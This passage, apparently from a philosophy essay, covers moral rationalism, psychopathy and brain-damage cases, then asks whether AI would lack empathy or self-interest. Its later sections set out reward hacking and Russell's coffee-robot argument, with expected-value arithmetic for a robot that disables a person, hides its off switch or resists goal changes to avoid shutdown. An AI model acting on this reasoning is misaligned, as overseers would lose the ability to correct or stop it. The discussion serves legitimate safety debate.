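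*Moral rationalism* is the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. If that is right, a rational person who judges an act right is moved by that judgement to do it. The best-known modern version comes from Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994). The philosopher Chris Zarpentine, who criticised it in 2007, sets out its three main claims.

- The *conceptual claim* is that calling an act morally required means that there is a reason to do it.
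- The *substantive claim* is that there really are requirements of reason that correspond to our moral requirements.
- The *practicality requirement* is that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational".

The practicality requirement follows from the conceptual claim. Smith holds that judging you have a reason to repay a loan means judging that you would want to repay it if you were fully rational. If you make that judgement and have no wish to repay, you fall short of a standard you have just accepted. But the wish does not have to be strong enough to make you repay. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, someone lies about his other commitments to get out of doing what he thinks he should, but he still has some motivation to do it.

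Smith agrees with Hume that every action requires a desire, but he thinks reasoning can create new desires and destroy old ones. He counts a person as fully rational if they have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberate correctly, and have desires that fit together under principles that justify them. His substantive claim is true only if all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. Smith admits that nobody has shown they would, but he is optimistic, partly because people have settled earlier disagreements, such as those over slavery and women's rights.

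Smith's main reason for linking judgement to motivation is that good people's motives change when their judgements do. If a friend convinces a conscientious woman that she ought to vote for a different party, she will normally want to vote for it. Smith thinks this is because she is rational. *Motivational externalists* disagree. As Finlay explains in *Metaethics* (2012), they hold that a moral judgement motivates people only if they also have some relevant desire. On this view, the woman may have a general desire to do what is right. Smith replies that good people care directly about things like fairness or their children's welfare, and that wanting to do right as such is a kind of fetish. That seems too harsh, since plenty of decent people want to do the right thing before they have worked out what it is.

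### Nichols's argument from psychopathy

In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that people with psychopathy threaten rationalism. One of his arguments runs roughly as follows.

1. If moral judgement comes from the ability to reason, people whose moral judgement is defective should have a defect in their reasoning that explains it.
2. People with psychopathy have defective moral judgement, because they do not distinguish moral rules from conventions.
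3. They have no defect in their reasoning that would explain this.
4. They do have an emotional defect that would explain it, a weak response to other people's distress.
5. So moral judgement depends on emotion, and not on reason alone.

A rationalist might reject the third premise and say that people with psychopathy are bad at seeing things from someone else's point of view. But autistic children usually find this harder, and they still distinguished moral rules from conventions in another of Blair's experiments.

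The second premise is weaker. It relies on Blair's first study of offenders. When Aharoni and colleagues improved the test, total psychopathy scores made no difference to the results. They concluded in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* that there is too little evidence to infer that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

Nichols also attacked Smith's claim that moral judgement and motivation go together as a matter of meaning. If they do, ordinary speakers should deny that an unmoved person really understands that hurting people is wrong. Nichols told students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows it is wrong but doesn't care. Most said he did understand this. But the students may have been using "understand" loosely, or may have overlooked what their own concepts imply.

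These two arguments are hard to combine because the first depends on people with psychopathy judging differently from everyone else, while the second works best if they judge in the same way. Someone who never really judged that hurting people was wrong can't be an example of a person who makes that judgement and feels nothing.

Nichols argues that moral judgement needs both rules about what is forbidden and an emotional response that gives some of those rules special weight. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), he tested this with disgust. People distinguished disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in much the same ways as they distinguish moral wrongs. Spitting need not harm anyone, so disgust itself seems to make people treat the rule as more than a convention. A rationalist can accept this as a fact about how people classify rules and still hold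 that reason determines which rules they ought to follow.

### Roskies's argument from brain damage

In 2003, the philosopher Adina Roskies cited patients with ventromedial damage, such as EVR, to argue against *strong internalism*, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected.

1. If strong internalism is true, anyone who judges an act right has at least some motivation to do it.
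2. Patients who suffered ventromedial damage as adults make ordinary moral judgements.
3. These judgements do not motivate them.
4. So strong internalism is false.

Smith could call the patients practically irrational, an exception his version of internalism allows. Roskies thinks that weakening the claim like this leaves internalists little to defend. If "irrational" just means "unmoved by one's own moral judgements", it is trivially true that rational people are moved by theirs.

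Michael Cholbi accepted that the patients reason normally about morality but denied that they have moral beliefs. In his view, they might grasp that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong too, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies (2006) replied in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that someone with only conditional beliefs could not answer the plain question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" The patients answer such questions the same way other people do.

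Cholbi also thought that people who are bad at working out what others believe cannot reliably report their own beliefs. Roskies pointed out that the patients pass the standard tests for understanding that other people can have false beliefs, but fail tests that also involve emotion, such as noticing that a tactless remark has hurt someone. She added that the mathematician Fermat could know that he believed his last theorem even if he had no reason to think anyone else did.

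Roskies argues that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who have trouble forming new memories but still know who they are. This would explain why EVR could reason well about moral dilemmas while the two Iowa patients, who were injured in infancy, reasoned like young children. The region also connects moral judgement to the parts of the brain that produce emotion and action. Most people are therefore motivated to do what they judge right, but only because their brains happen to work that way.

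Roskies makes a good case that the patients have moral beliefs, but it is harder to show that these beliefs do not move them at all. Someone who fails to act may still have some motivation that a stronger desire outweighs. Similarly, the philosopher Stephanie Leary suggests in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) that the patients' behaviour might come from standing desires for larger and more immediate rewards. The physical evidence is also unclear. In a 1990 experiment, patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat more when they merely looked at disturbing pictures, but they did when they had to describe them.

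EVR also had as much trouble acting on his judgements about restaurants and business partners as on any moral ones. If he was bad at acting on judgements in general, he fits Smith's description of a practically irrational person quite well.

### Replies on behalf of rationalism

Smith replies that people with psychopathy do not really make moral judgements, and that when they call an act wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong. Philosophers call this using a word in an "inverted commas" sense, an idea from R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare, who developed the psychopathy checklist). Smith compares these speakers to a woman blind from birth who applies colour words correctly with the help of a machine but arguably doesn't know what they mean. Sackris notes that other philosophers hold similar views. Jesse Prinz thinks that people with psychopathy lack moral concepts or have very different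 ones, and Victor Kumar credits them only with "proto moral judgments".

This reply needs evidence besides the missing motivation. If a moral judgement counts as real only when it motivates, nobody could be a counterexample. Zarpentine adds that Smith's conceptual claim relies on how people ordinarily use moral words, and that people ordinarily say psychopaths make moral judgements.

In *Moral unreason*, Maibom (2005) defends rationalism differently, arguing that people with psychopathy also have impaired practical reason. They may fix on a goal and fail to consider anything else that bears on the decision, including other people's welfare, the law, and any moral principles they hold. Newman's experiments on attention and Hare's story of the man who beat a shopkeeper both fit this explanation. Maibom concludes that rationalists can explain these moral failings as well as *sentimentalists*,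 who think morality depends on feeling. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, Kennett (2006) also finds the evidence perfectly compatible with rationalism.

A person with psychopathy may reason well enough in some situations and still treat people callously. Andrei Zavaliy argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoral people irrational is either factually false or conceptually problematic. It is false of many of them if "irrational" means bad at reaching one's own goals. If the word means indifferent to moral reasons, anyone who calls them irrational is assuming the point in dispute, which is whether such indifference is a failure of reason.

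Coates thinks rationalists should instead accept that the main problem in psychopathy is emotional (*Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, 2017). He draws on Damasio's work to argue that feelings are part of how people respond to reasons, so an emotional deficit can make a person less responsive to reason. This view fits the evidence better, but it makes rationalism much harder to tell apart from sentimentalism.

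By 2018 Maibom herself doubted that psychopathy could settle the dispute. She pointed out that the research shows abilities that are reduced but hardly ever absent, and that it mixes different kinds of people. Those with more anxiety tend to be more violent and impulsive but may have fewer emotional deficits. She also doubted that people with psychopathy cannot empathise. In a 2015 brain-wave experiment, they noticed other people's pain as quickly as anyone but soon stopped attending to it, which looks more like a lack of interest than a lack of ability.

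Maibom compares this with the way ordinary people love their dogs and eat meat from factory farms. Both sides' arguments require people who have no moral feeling, and people with psychopathy don't fit that description if they can empathise but often don't. Even where a deficit is well established, philosophers can disagree about which side it supports. A weak response to threats, for example, is an emotional deficit, but it also makes people worse at learning from their mistakes.

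### Kennett's argument from autism

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that a lack of empathy does not by itself explain why some people with psychopathy have so little conscience. Psychologists often describe autistic people as lacking empathy too, yet many autistic people are conscientious and think seriously about what they owe to others. An autistic man might not notice that a colleague is close to tears, but once told, he may feel obliged to help and rearrange his day to do so. Kennett thinks this supports Immanuel Kant's view that the moral motive is respect for duty, and counts against Hume's view that morality is based on feeling.

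Other philosophers accept her examples but not her conclusion. Victoria McGeer suggests that autistic people's moral concern may grow out of a strong desire for order, which would make it a feeling, though not empathy. David Shoemaker doubts that it is moral concern, because autistic people may only need to follow whatever rules they have learned. Anneli Jefferson and Katrina Sifferd take a more favourable view in *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, writing that autistic people generally care about being able to justify their actions to others but depend less on others' approval. Applying rules consistently can also protect them from joining in when people around them make convenient exceptions.

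A more basic objection is that Kennett underrates autistic people's concern for others. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that it is far from clear that autistic people lack moral empathy, and that non-autistic people also have trouble empathising with autistic people. Jones's comparison of boys and Bird's brain scans of autistic adults support this objection.

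Many autistic people therefore seem to have trouble with cognitive empathy but not with concern. If so, they are poor evidence for Kant's view, because a follower of Hume can say that they act morally out of concern for others. Kennett's argument still shows that people can be conscientious without easily understanding what others think and feel. It also makes it plausible that moral concern can develop in more than one way, for instance through sympathy in one person and a commitment to fairness in another.

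### Intelligence and full rationality

The human cases weigh heavily against the claim that intelligence guarantees good motives. The young woman from Iowa is one counterexample. Her case counts even if Nichols and Roskies are wrong about moral judgement, because the claim is about people's motives, not their sincere beliefs. Similarly, Bostrom does not rest his orthogonality thesis on Hume's theory.

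Smith claims that a fully rational person would be moved to do right. Full rationality in this sense demands far more than a high IQ, including having every relevant true belief and no false ones. Zarpentine suggests that some people with psychopathy may be fully rational, but no human being meets that standard. So neither people with psychopathy nor kind people can show whether Smith's claim is true.

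The dispute about full rationality therefore depends mostly on argument. Smith accuses the rational amoralist of arrogance for trusting his own opinion about what there is reason to do when nearly everyone else disagrees. Zarpentine replies that the amoralist can reasonably doubt that fully rational people would all agree. Even if people did come to agree, it might be because their feelings changed, not because they reasoned better. He cites Richard Rorty, who credited the moral progress of the last two centuries largely to sad and sentimental stories. Smith can answer that a story may move people by showing them a truth they had overlooked, such as how much a slave suffers. But two readers could learn the same facts from a story, and only one might be moved to help. Smith would have to show that the other reader had made a mistake in reasoning, without simply counting indifference as one.

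## Whether AI would lack empathy unless it is built in

Even if Smith is right about fully rational beings, no real machine will be fully rational, and what a machine cares about will depend on how it works. Byrnes, who used the example of sociopaths, has made the most detailed attempt to use unusual people to predict what machines will be like. In *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Shapira introduces him as a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute. Byrnes works on "brain-like" AI, a future kind of machine that would learn roughly as the human brain does.

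### The argument from sociopaths

"Sociopath" informally refers to much the same people as "psychopath". Byrnes means the high-functioning ones, who manage their lives well. His argument is as follows, with the unstated steps filled in.

1. Some sociopaths are intelligent and competent.
2. So the brain's way of learning can produce intelligence without ordinary compassion.
3. Ordinary compassion depends on specific innate circuits, and learning does not produce it without them.
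4. A machine could learn as the brain does and not have those circuits.
5. Nobody yet knows how to build the circuits, and designers can make a capable machine without them.
6. So brain-like AI will lack compassion unless someone works out how to add it and then does so.

The cases of psychopathy and early brain damage bear mainly on the first two steps of Byrnes's argument. He needs a theory of the brain to support the remaining steps.

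### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* is useless at birth and becomes useful as it learns, like an untrained neural network. He estimates that it makes up 96% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, the amygdala, the striatum and the cerebellum. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures at the base of the brain that he thinks are genetically built to work from birth. It keeps a sleeping person breathing and sends the rewards that shape what the learning subsystem learns. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic summary, says that the learning subsystem can learn almost anything and that the steering subsystem determines what it has to learn.

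When a child touches a hot stove, the steering subsystem sends a negative reward, and afterwards even the thought of touching the stove is unpleasant. Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It became very good at winning because its programmers rewarded it for winning, and the same learning method would have made it very good at losing if they had rewarded that instead.

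The designers of a brain-like machine would also have to choose its rewards. Byrnes thinks they would need to include something like curiosity, or the machine might never learn much. He sees no such need for human social instincts. A machine that invents solar cells, for example, has no obvious use for a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge.

Neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain divides this way. Byrnes says a few agree with him, a few disagree, and a great many have never considered the idea.

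Byrnes argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that social instincts are innate, using the example of the wish to be liked or admired. Children want admiration from a very young age, before it does them any obvious good, and adults want it even from people who can't help them. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career. The wish also varies a lot between people and seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths. He thinks such variation is typical of innate drives, such as hunger, but not of learned habits. Nearly everyone, for example, learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails.

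Variation between people is weak evidence that the wish is built in, because people also differ enormously in chess skill and politeness, which are learned. The wish's early appearance is better evidence, although babies start learning about people on their first day.

### Where the human evidence stops

The young woman from Iowa supports the first two steps better than most adults with psychopathy do, because her injury came so early.

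Byrnes says that sociopaths do have some social instincts, but very different ones from other people's. A man who enjoys humiliating a rival cares a good deal about other people, though not kindly. So sociopaths aren't examples of a brain that learned without social instincts, and as far as anyone knows there are none. A machine with no social instincts would lack a sociopath's spite and love of dominance as well as a kind person's sympathy.

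The human cases also can't show that compassion is an extra part that a simpler brain would lack. A sociopath's brain isn't known to be simpler than anyone else's. People with Williams syndrome are missing genes but seek out company more than others do, so losing genes can strengthen a social drive. Twin studies suggest that genes influence how much people share others' feelings, but genes could do that by affecting how easily a child learns to care. The Iowa woman's injury was to the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. His theory can explain this, because an innate response to other people's feelings would need some learned idea of other people, but her case gives no particular reason to look for compassion in the hypothalamus.

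Byrnes says that a brain-like machine is strictly easier to build without compassion. If he is right that compassion requires circuits that have to be built in, this follows, because leaving them out is less work. If compassion instead develops through learning about other people, designers might have to work to prevent it.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has since tried to work out which human drives would be worth copying. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he focuses on two. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant when other people feel good and unpleasant when they feel bad. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant when other people think well of you, including people you only imagine.

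Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful machine. If the machine wanted only for people to feel pleasure, it might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. It would have affective empathy and concern, but it would still do great harm because it would care about how people feel and not what they want. Most kind people would never do this. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward stops them, since it leads people to respect each other's wishes, absorb social norms and take pride in being decent.

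A machine that wanted approval could brainwash people into admiring it if it had enough power, and one that was honest only for fear of exposure could lie once it was sure it wouldn't be caught. In Byrnes's imagined debate between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist replies that people also care about seeing themselves as honest. Byrnes says he hates being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that motives like this can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of mind.

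A machine capable of sympathy might still be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or so concerned about teddy bears that it spent resources on their welfare. Byrnes would also leave out some human drives, such as bloodlust and teenage angst. His favourite plan is to build a machine that loves working out what is true and telling people about it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

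Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, a machine without compassion might be acceptable, just as a scrupulous but unfeeling accountant is. Designers would still have to make the machine scrupulous.

### Whether intelligence needs empathy or emotion

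Byrnes's argument would fail if a machine needed empathy, or emotion of some kind, to become highly intelligent, because designers who left it out would not get a capable machine.

In a 2011 paper on emotional control in advanced AI, the physicist Claudius Gros argued that any advanced intelligence would need something that does the job emotions do in humans. An agent with long-term goals constantly has to decide what to pursue next, and it never has enough information, time or computing power to work out the best answer. Gros argued that emotions solve this problem in humans through chemical signals that spread widely through the brain and change which short-term goals seem worth pursuing.

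EVR fits Gros's argument well. He could compare restaurants all afternoon because he had no sense of when he had compared them enough. Jo Cameron is harder to fit, since she has run her life with very little anxiety, though she has plenty of other feelings. But even if Gros is right, his argument doesn't show that intelligence needs empathy. A system that ranks goals and cuts off deliberation could work as well in a swindler as in a nurse. The system need not involve feeling, either. A robot might feel nothing when a signal shifts it from exploring to recharging, even if engineers call that signal an emotion.

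The case that AI could develop empathy without having it built in starts from the need to predict people. An agent that has to work with humans, or outwit them, must have some idea of what they want. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that people get this by simulating one another almost constantly, and that the simulations carry a weak drive to give others what they want. For example, people often enjoy doing a small favour for a stranger, or falling into step with someone in a dance. If the same is true of machines, making an AI better at following instructions would mean making it better at simulating humans, which would also make it somewhat kinder. A machine without empathy would then be limited in its intelligence, because it could not understand people well enough to achieve much.

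People with psychopathic traits are evidence against the strong version of this claim. On average they are slightly worse at reading others, which fits the claim, but many of them probably do it as well as anyone. Skilled torturers and bullies also need to know what hurts their victims.

Byrnes's theory explains how someone could simulate another person's feelings without being kind. When you see a man get punched in the stomach, your brain represents his stomach partly as it would your own, and for a moment you start to cringe. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It is quick and involuntary, and he thinks innate circuits can respond to it in different ways, so the man's pain may upset you if he is a friend but please you if he is a rival. Ordinary empathy, on this account, occurs when the signal is strong and lasts long enough for your feelings to match his. Even then,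 you might look away instead of helping. Byrnes presents this as a sketch of the kind of mechanism researchers should look for, and says he has no well-researched answer.

A weaker version of the empathy argument is that a mind needs some feeling for others to learn to understand people. Psychopathy doesn't rule this out, because people with psychopathy probably had some such feeling as children. But a machine might not have to learn about people as a child does, since it could read what they have written.

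### Reward-trained agents and language models

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes makes a stronger claim about future machines. He expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

A lack of compassion wouldn't be enough to make a machine behave like this. The professor with auto-activation deficit cared about very little, and he sat quietly in his chair. Byrnes gives a further reason, based on how machines become capable. An AI that can found a company or invent a new science must have some way of finding the rare actions that work, and he thinks there are only two ways in practice.

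One is to want an outcome and search for ways to bring it about. Engineers produce this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things and learns from rewards. Such a program will get the reward in any way its programmers forgot to prevent. If they reward it when a person is happy, it may end up drugging the person. If they punish it for lying, they may only teach it not to get caught. Byrnes doesn't mind this in a program that plays chess or designs chips, where the worst tricks do little harm.

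The other way is to imitate people who already know what works. Language models begin by learning to predict human writing, and Byrnes thinks almost all their abilities come from this stage. Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that imitates them won't be ruthless by default either. His argument from missing circuits therefore doesn't apply straightforwardly to these models. A model can learn how sympathetic people write and act without any programmer understanding how the hypothalamus produces sympathy. It also learns how cruel people write and act, and which behavior it imitates depends on later training and on what the user asks for.

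Some developers are trying to influence whether AI has empathy. Observer's *Anthropic Philosopher Amanda Askell Says Claude May Replace Her Job One Day* (2026) reports that Askell, whose team shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models, wants AI to get very good at ethics and at empathy "in hopefully the right way". Being very good at empathy could mean understanding people's feelings or caring about them. A model that always finds the right words for a grieving user has shown that it understands, which is called cognitive empathy, but a con artist can do the same without caring.

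Byrnes doesn't expect language models to stay gentle. He argues that either they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and engineers will turn to another design that pursues outcomes, or engineers will change the models until they pursue outcomes themselves. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) repeats his claim that the brain's learning algorithm is different from a language model and more powerful.

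*6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes this dispute as a culture clash. One side reasons from the theory of goal-seeking agents and expects AI to be ruthless. The other points out that humans and language models, the only capable minds anyone has observed, mostly aren't.

A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a better objection than the optimist in the post does. Developers already train language models heavily with rewards, on top of imitation, and a system that starts with human-like goals might keep them as it gets better at pursuing outcomes. Byrnes answers by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asking whether they would invent new sciences, as humans did. He thinks they could do so only if something kept selecting the ideas that worked, and that the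 results of this selection would gradually replace the kindness and everything else the models had learned from human writing.

But humans also spent thousands of years keeping the ideas that worked, and most of them still loved their children. Byrnes can reply that human babies are born with the relevant drives, so each generation gets them afresh, whereas a language model learned considerate behavior only once. The disagreement is about whether concern acquired by imitation can last when nothing renews it. Human cases help little here because, if Byrnes is right about the brain, nobody acquires concern for others purely by imitation.

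### Comparing AI with psychopaths

Journalists have compared AI with psychopaths for years, under headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths". Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines where the comparison holds. She begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model could fairly be said to learn about grief in the same way.

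Nerantzi argues that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and can both reason well about how to reach their goals. She compares only the textbook "rational agent", which chooses whatever action best achieves the goal it has been given, with the "successful" psychopath, who is callous and manipulative but not impulsive. Researchers have found few such psychopaths, so she is comparing AI with a rather idealised human being.

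She also describes how psychopaths differ from AI. Psychopaths are conscious, and nobody has good evidence that AI is. They could in principle feel remorse but don't, whereas a machine that can't feel anything couldn't. People can also reconsider their goals, while an AI agent, as she defines it, only selects actions to reach goals that someone else has set.

This last difference matters more than Nerantzi allows. She describes both psychopaths and AI as "rationally self-interested". The psychopath wants money, comfort and admiration for himself, but an AI that works to shorten hospital waiting lists isn't self-interested just because it does so well. It might resist being switched off because, as Bostrom argues, it couldn't pursue its goal if it were off. Anyone who takes the comparison literally will expect AI to be greedy and vain, and may overlook a machine that harms people while pursuing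 a goal that sounds unselfish.

Her evidence about psychopaths is also open to question, because it rests partly on Blair's finding that they can't tell moral rules from conventions, which Aharoni's improved test did not support. She also cites Damasio's patient Elliot to show that people need emotion to make decisions. If so, a machine without emotions must have something else that helps it decide, as Gros thought.

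Nerantzi mainly asks whether someone must have moral emotions to be morally responsible, and whether the criminal law should punish only those who are. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes. If a lack of guilt and compassion doesn't excuse a human offender, it can't by itself be the reason an AI is not to blame. Someone who thinks that blaming an AI makes no sense needs to point to another difference, such as its inability to suffer a punishment or to choose its own goals. Someone who thinks that moral emotions are necessary for blame must either excuse psychopaths or say that the law may lock people up for reasons other than blame, such as protecting the public.

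### What people expect of clever machines

Survey evidence is more mixed than the headlines, which suggest that people readily imagine a brilliant machine with no conscience. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare characters including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Some questions were about feelings, such as which of two characters was more capable of feeling pain, and others were about abilities such as memory and planning. Answers about morality, meaning the capacity to tell right from wrong and try to do right, correlated with answers about planning and thought rather than those about feeling. People credited the robot with some of these abilities but hardly any feelings.

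People seem to associate moral motivation more with a capable mind than with a sensitive one, which is close to Smith's view and far from Hume's. But the survey didn't vary the robot's intelligence, so it can't show whether people would expect a more intelligent robot to be more moral. The survey also included God, which may have strengthened the link between great ability and goodness.

People are more cautious about relying on a machine's morals. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people didn't want machines to make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving or war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor fully feel. Their reluctance was hard to remove, even when the researchers described the machine as more expert or more able to feel.

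## Whether AI could understand the world without self-interest

A machine without compassion might still be fairly safe if it had no wish to survive or gain power. Pinker, Zador and LeCun think machines won't have this wish unless someone builds it in. Their critics reply that a machine could protect itself and gain power anyway, because doing so would help it complete whatever task it had.

### Where the desire to dominate comes from

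In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns. An animal can use its horns to fight for rank, but having horns doesn't make it want rank. Among our primate ancestors, clever individuals used their intelligence to gain status and so had more offspring. Zador and LeCun think this is why people assume that intelligence and ambition go together. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so they think it has no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

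Pinker makes the same argument by separating beliefs from desires. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and adds that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. He sees these goals as a peculiarity of our species.

Zador and LeCun support the argument with the examples of two other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females don't seek dominance, though the males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

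Comparing the sexes is reasonable, since male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent. But Zador and LeCun give no measurements, and the sexes differ in more than testosterone. Their remark about people goes further than personality studies of scientists can support. The examples also concern only dominance. A female elephant that never fights for rank still looks for water and avoids lions, so her behavior shows that an intelligent animal can lack the desire to rule others but doesn't show that it can lack self-interest.

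AI could also acquire human drives without evolving, because language models learn from text written by people, who did evolve. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that such models may come to pursue goals nobody chose, either by imitating human drives or by seeking users' approval. LawZero is a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

### Russell's coffee robot

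*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook discussion in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Zador and LeCun by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button to disable that person first. Russell pointed out that pressing it is the robot's best plan, even if the robot has no survival instinct, hatred or desire for power.

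Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. If it stays on, it succeeds 95% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the person will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 if it leaves the person alone and 0.95 if it presses the button.

More generally, let p be the chance that someone switches the robot off and s its chance of success if it stays on. By pressing the button, it gains

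s − (1 − p)s = ps

In the example, the gain is 0.10 × 0.95, or 0.095 points. The gain is positive whenever there is some chance of a shutdown and some chance of success. The robot gets no points for surviving, but it still does better by preventing its own shutdown. This is the instrumental self-preservation that Bostrom described.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. If r is the chance that they destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, pressing the button is worth (1 − r)s, which is better than leaving the person alone only when r is smaller than p. The table covers this risk and two other changes to the example.

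| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Presses the button | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| Presses it, with a 20% risk of retaliation | 0.80 × 0.95 | 0.760 |
| Presses it, with a penalty of 0.5 points | 0.95 − 0.50 | 0.450 |
| Hides its off switch, with no penalty | 0.95 | 0.950 |

Zador is right that a robot that people can easily defeat would usually do better to leave them alone, but this protects people only while they are stronger than the robot. He also said that an all-powerful robot could protect itself harmlessly, for example by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

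### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only if people clever enough to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it a bad goal with no safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes.

He first argued that goals end. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no reason to stay on, and anyone can switch it off. This is true of Russell's robot, but the robot disables the person before delivering the coffee. Many jobs also have no natural end. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

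LeCun also proposed adding safeguards to the goal. In the table, a penalty of half a point is enough to stop the robot pressing the button, but the penalty has to be larger than what the robot would gain by pressing it. If the coffee were worth 100 points, pressing the button would gain the robot 9.5 points, and a half-point penalty would not stop it. The safeguards also have to cover every way of avoiding a shutdown, including hiding the switch.

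Pinker thinks a truly intelligent machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam would not flood a town to do it, because intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what people mean by their instructions. But the machine could know that the townspeople don't want to drown and still give that no weight. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something allows for this.

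LeCun's most practical suggestion was that people should be able to update a machine's goals when problems appear, much as parents and lawmakers correct human behaviour. He expected this to be easier with machines because engineers can change their goals directly. But a robot rewarded only for delivering coffee would deliver less of it if someone changed its goal to making tea. It therefore has the same reason to prevent that change as to prevent a shutdown, unless its designers find a way to remove that reason.

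LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether people would correct mistakes in time. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong goal. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in this, because people had noticed the bad effects and fixed them. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity's survival.

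LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, arguing that otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. But an animal that finds its food alone may have little to gain from dominating others. Instrumental goals can be very strong in people. Most of us want money mainly for what it buys, and we work for decades to get it.

### Why placid people don't settle the dispute

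Russell claims that a being with goals will usually have reasons to protect itself, whatever it feels. His claim doesn't depend on every intelligent being having a built-in fear of death, so Jo Cameron is not strong evidence for LeCun's side, even though she is very placid and is not known for seeking power.

Cameron's decision to have her thumb treated fits his claim quite well, since pain did not drive her to it. However, she may also value her health for its own sake, as most people do. Her case therefore can't show that instrumental reasons alone would have been enough.

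The police officer with auto-activation deficit, who took no interest in his own health, isn't a counterexample to Russell either, because he had no plans that required him to stay healthy. A real test would need someone who pursued an ambitious goal but placed no value on their own life or comfort, and researchers have not found anyone who clearly fits that description.

Human cases can show that a particular fear or drive is not necessary for intelligence. Whether a machine will resist shutdown depends on how it chooses its actions, what its goals are, and what it can do about people in its way. If having a goal creates the danger, one solution is to build a machine without goals.

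### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world like a "selfless idealized and platonic scientist". He compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he says he means a theoretical scientist who tries to understand data that others have collected, not one who plans experiments. He also compares the system to the laws of physics, which determine how an apple falls but have no preference about whom it hits.

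Fornasiere and colleagues say that an AI acts as an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and *affordances*, the things it can do. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the affordances. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A program that sorts photographs has no preference if it learns only from how often each kind occurs, but it does have one if its designers give one kind double weight.

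The training plan has several parts.

1. *Label the data.* Software turns "the Earth is flat" into "a website said in 2025 that the Earth is flat". The new sentence is true even though the website is wrong. Only direct measurements, proofs and the like go in as plain facts.
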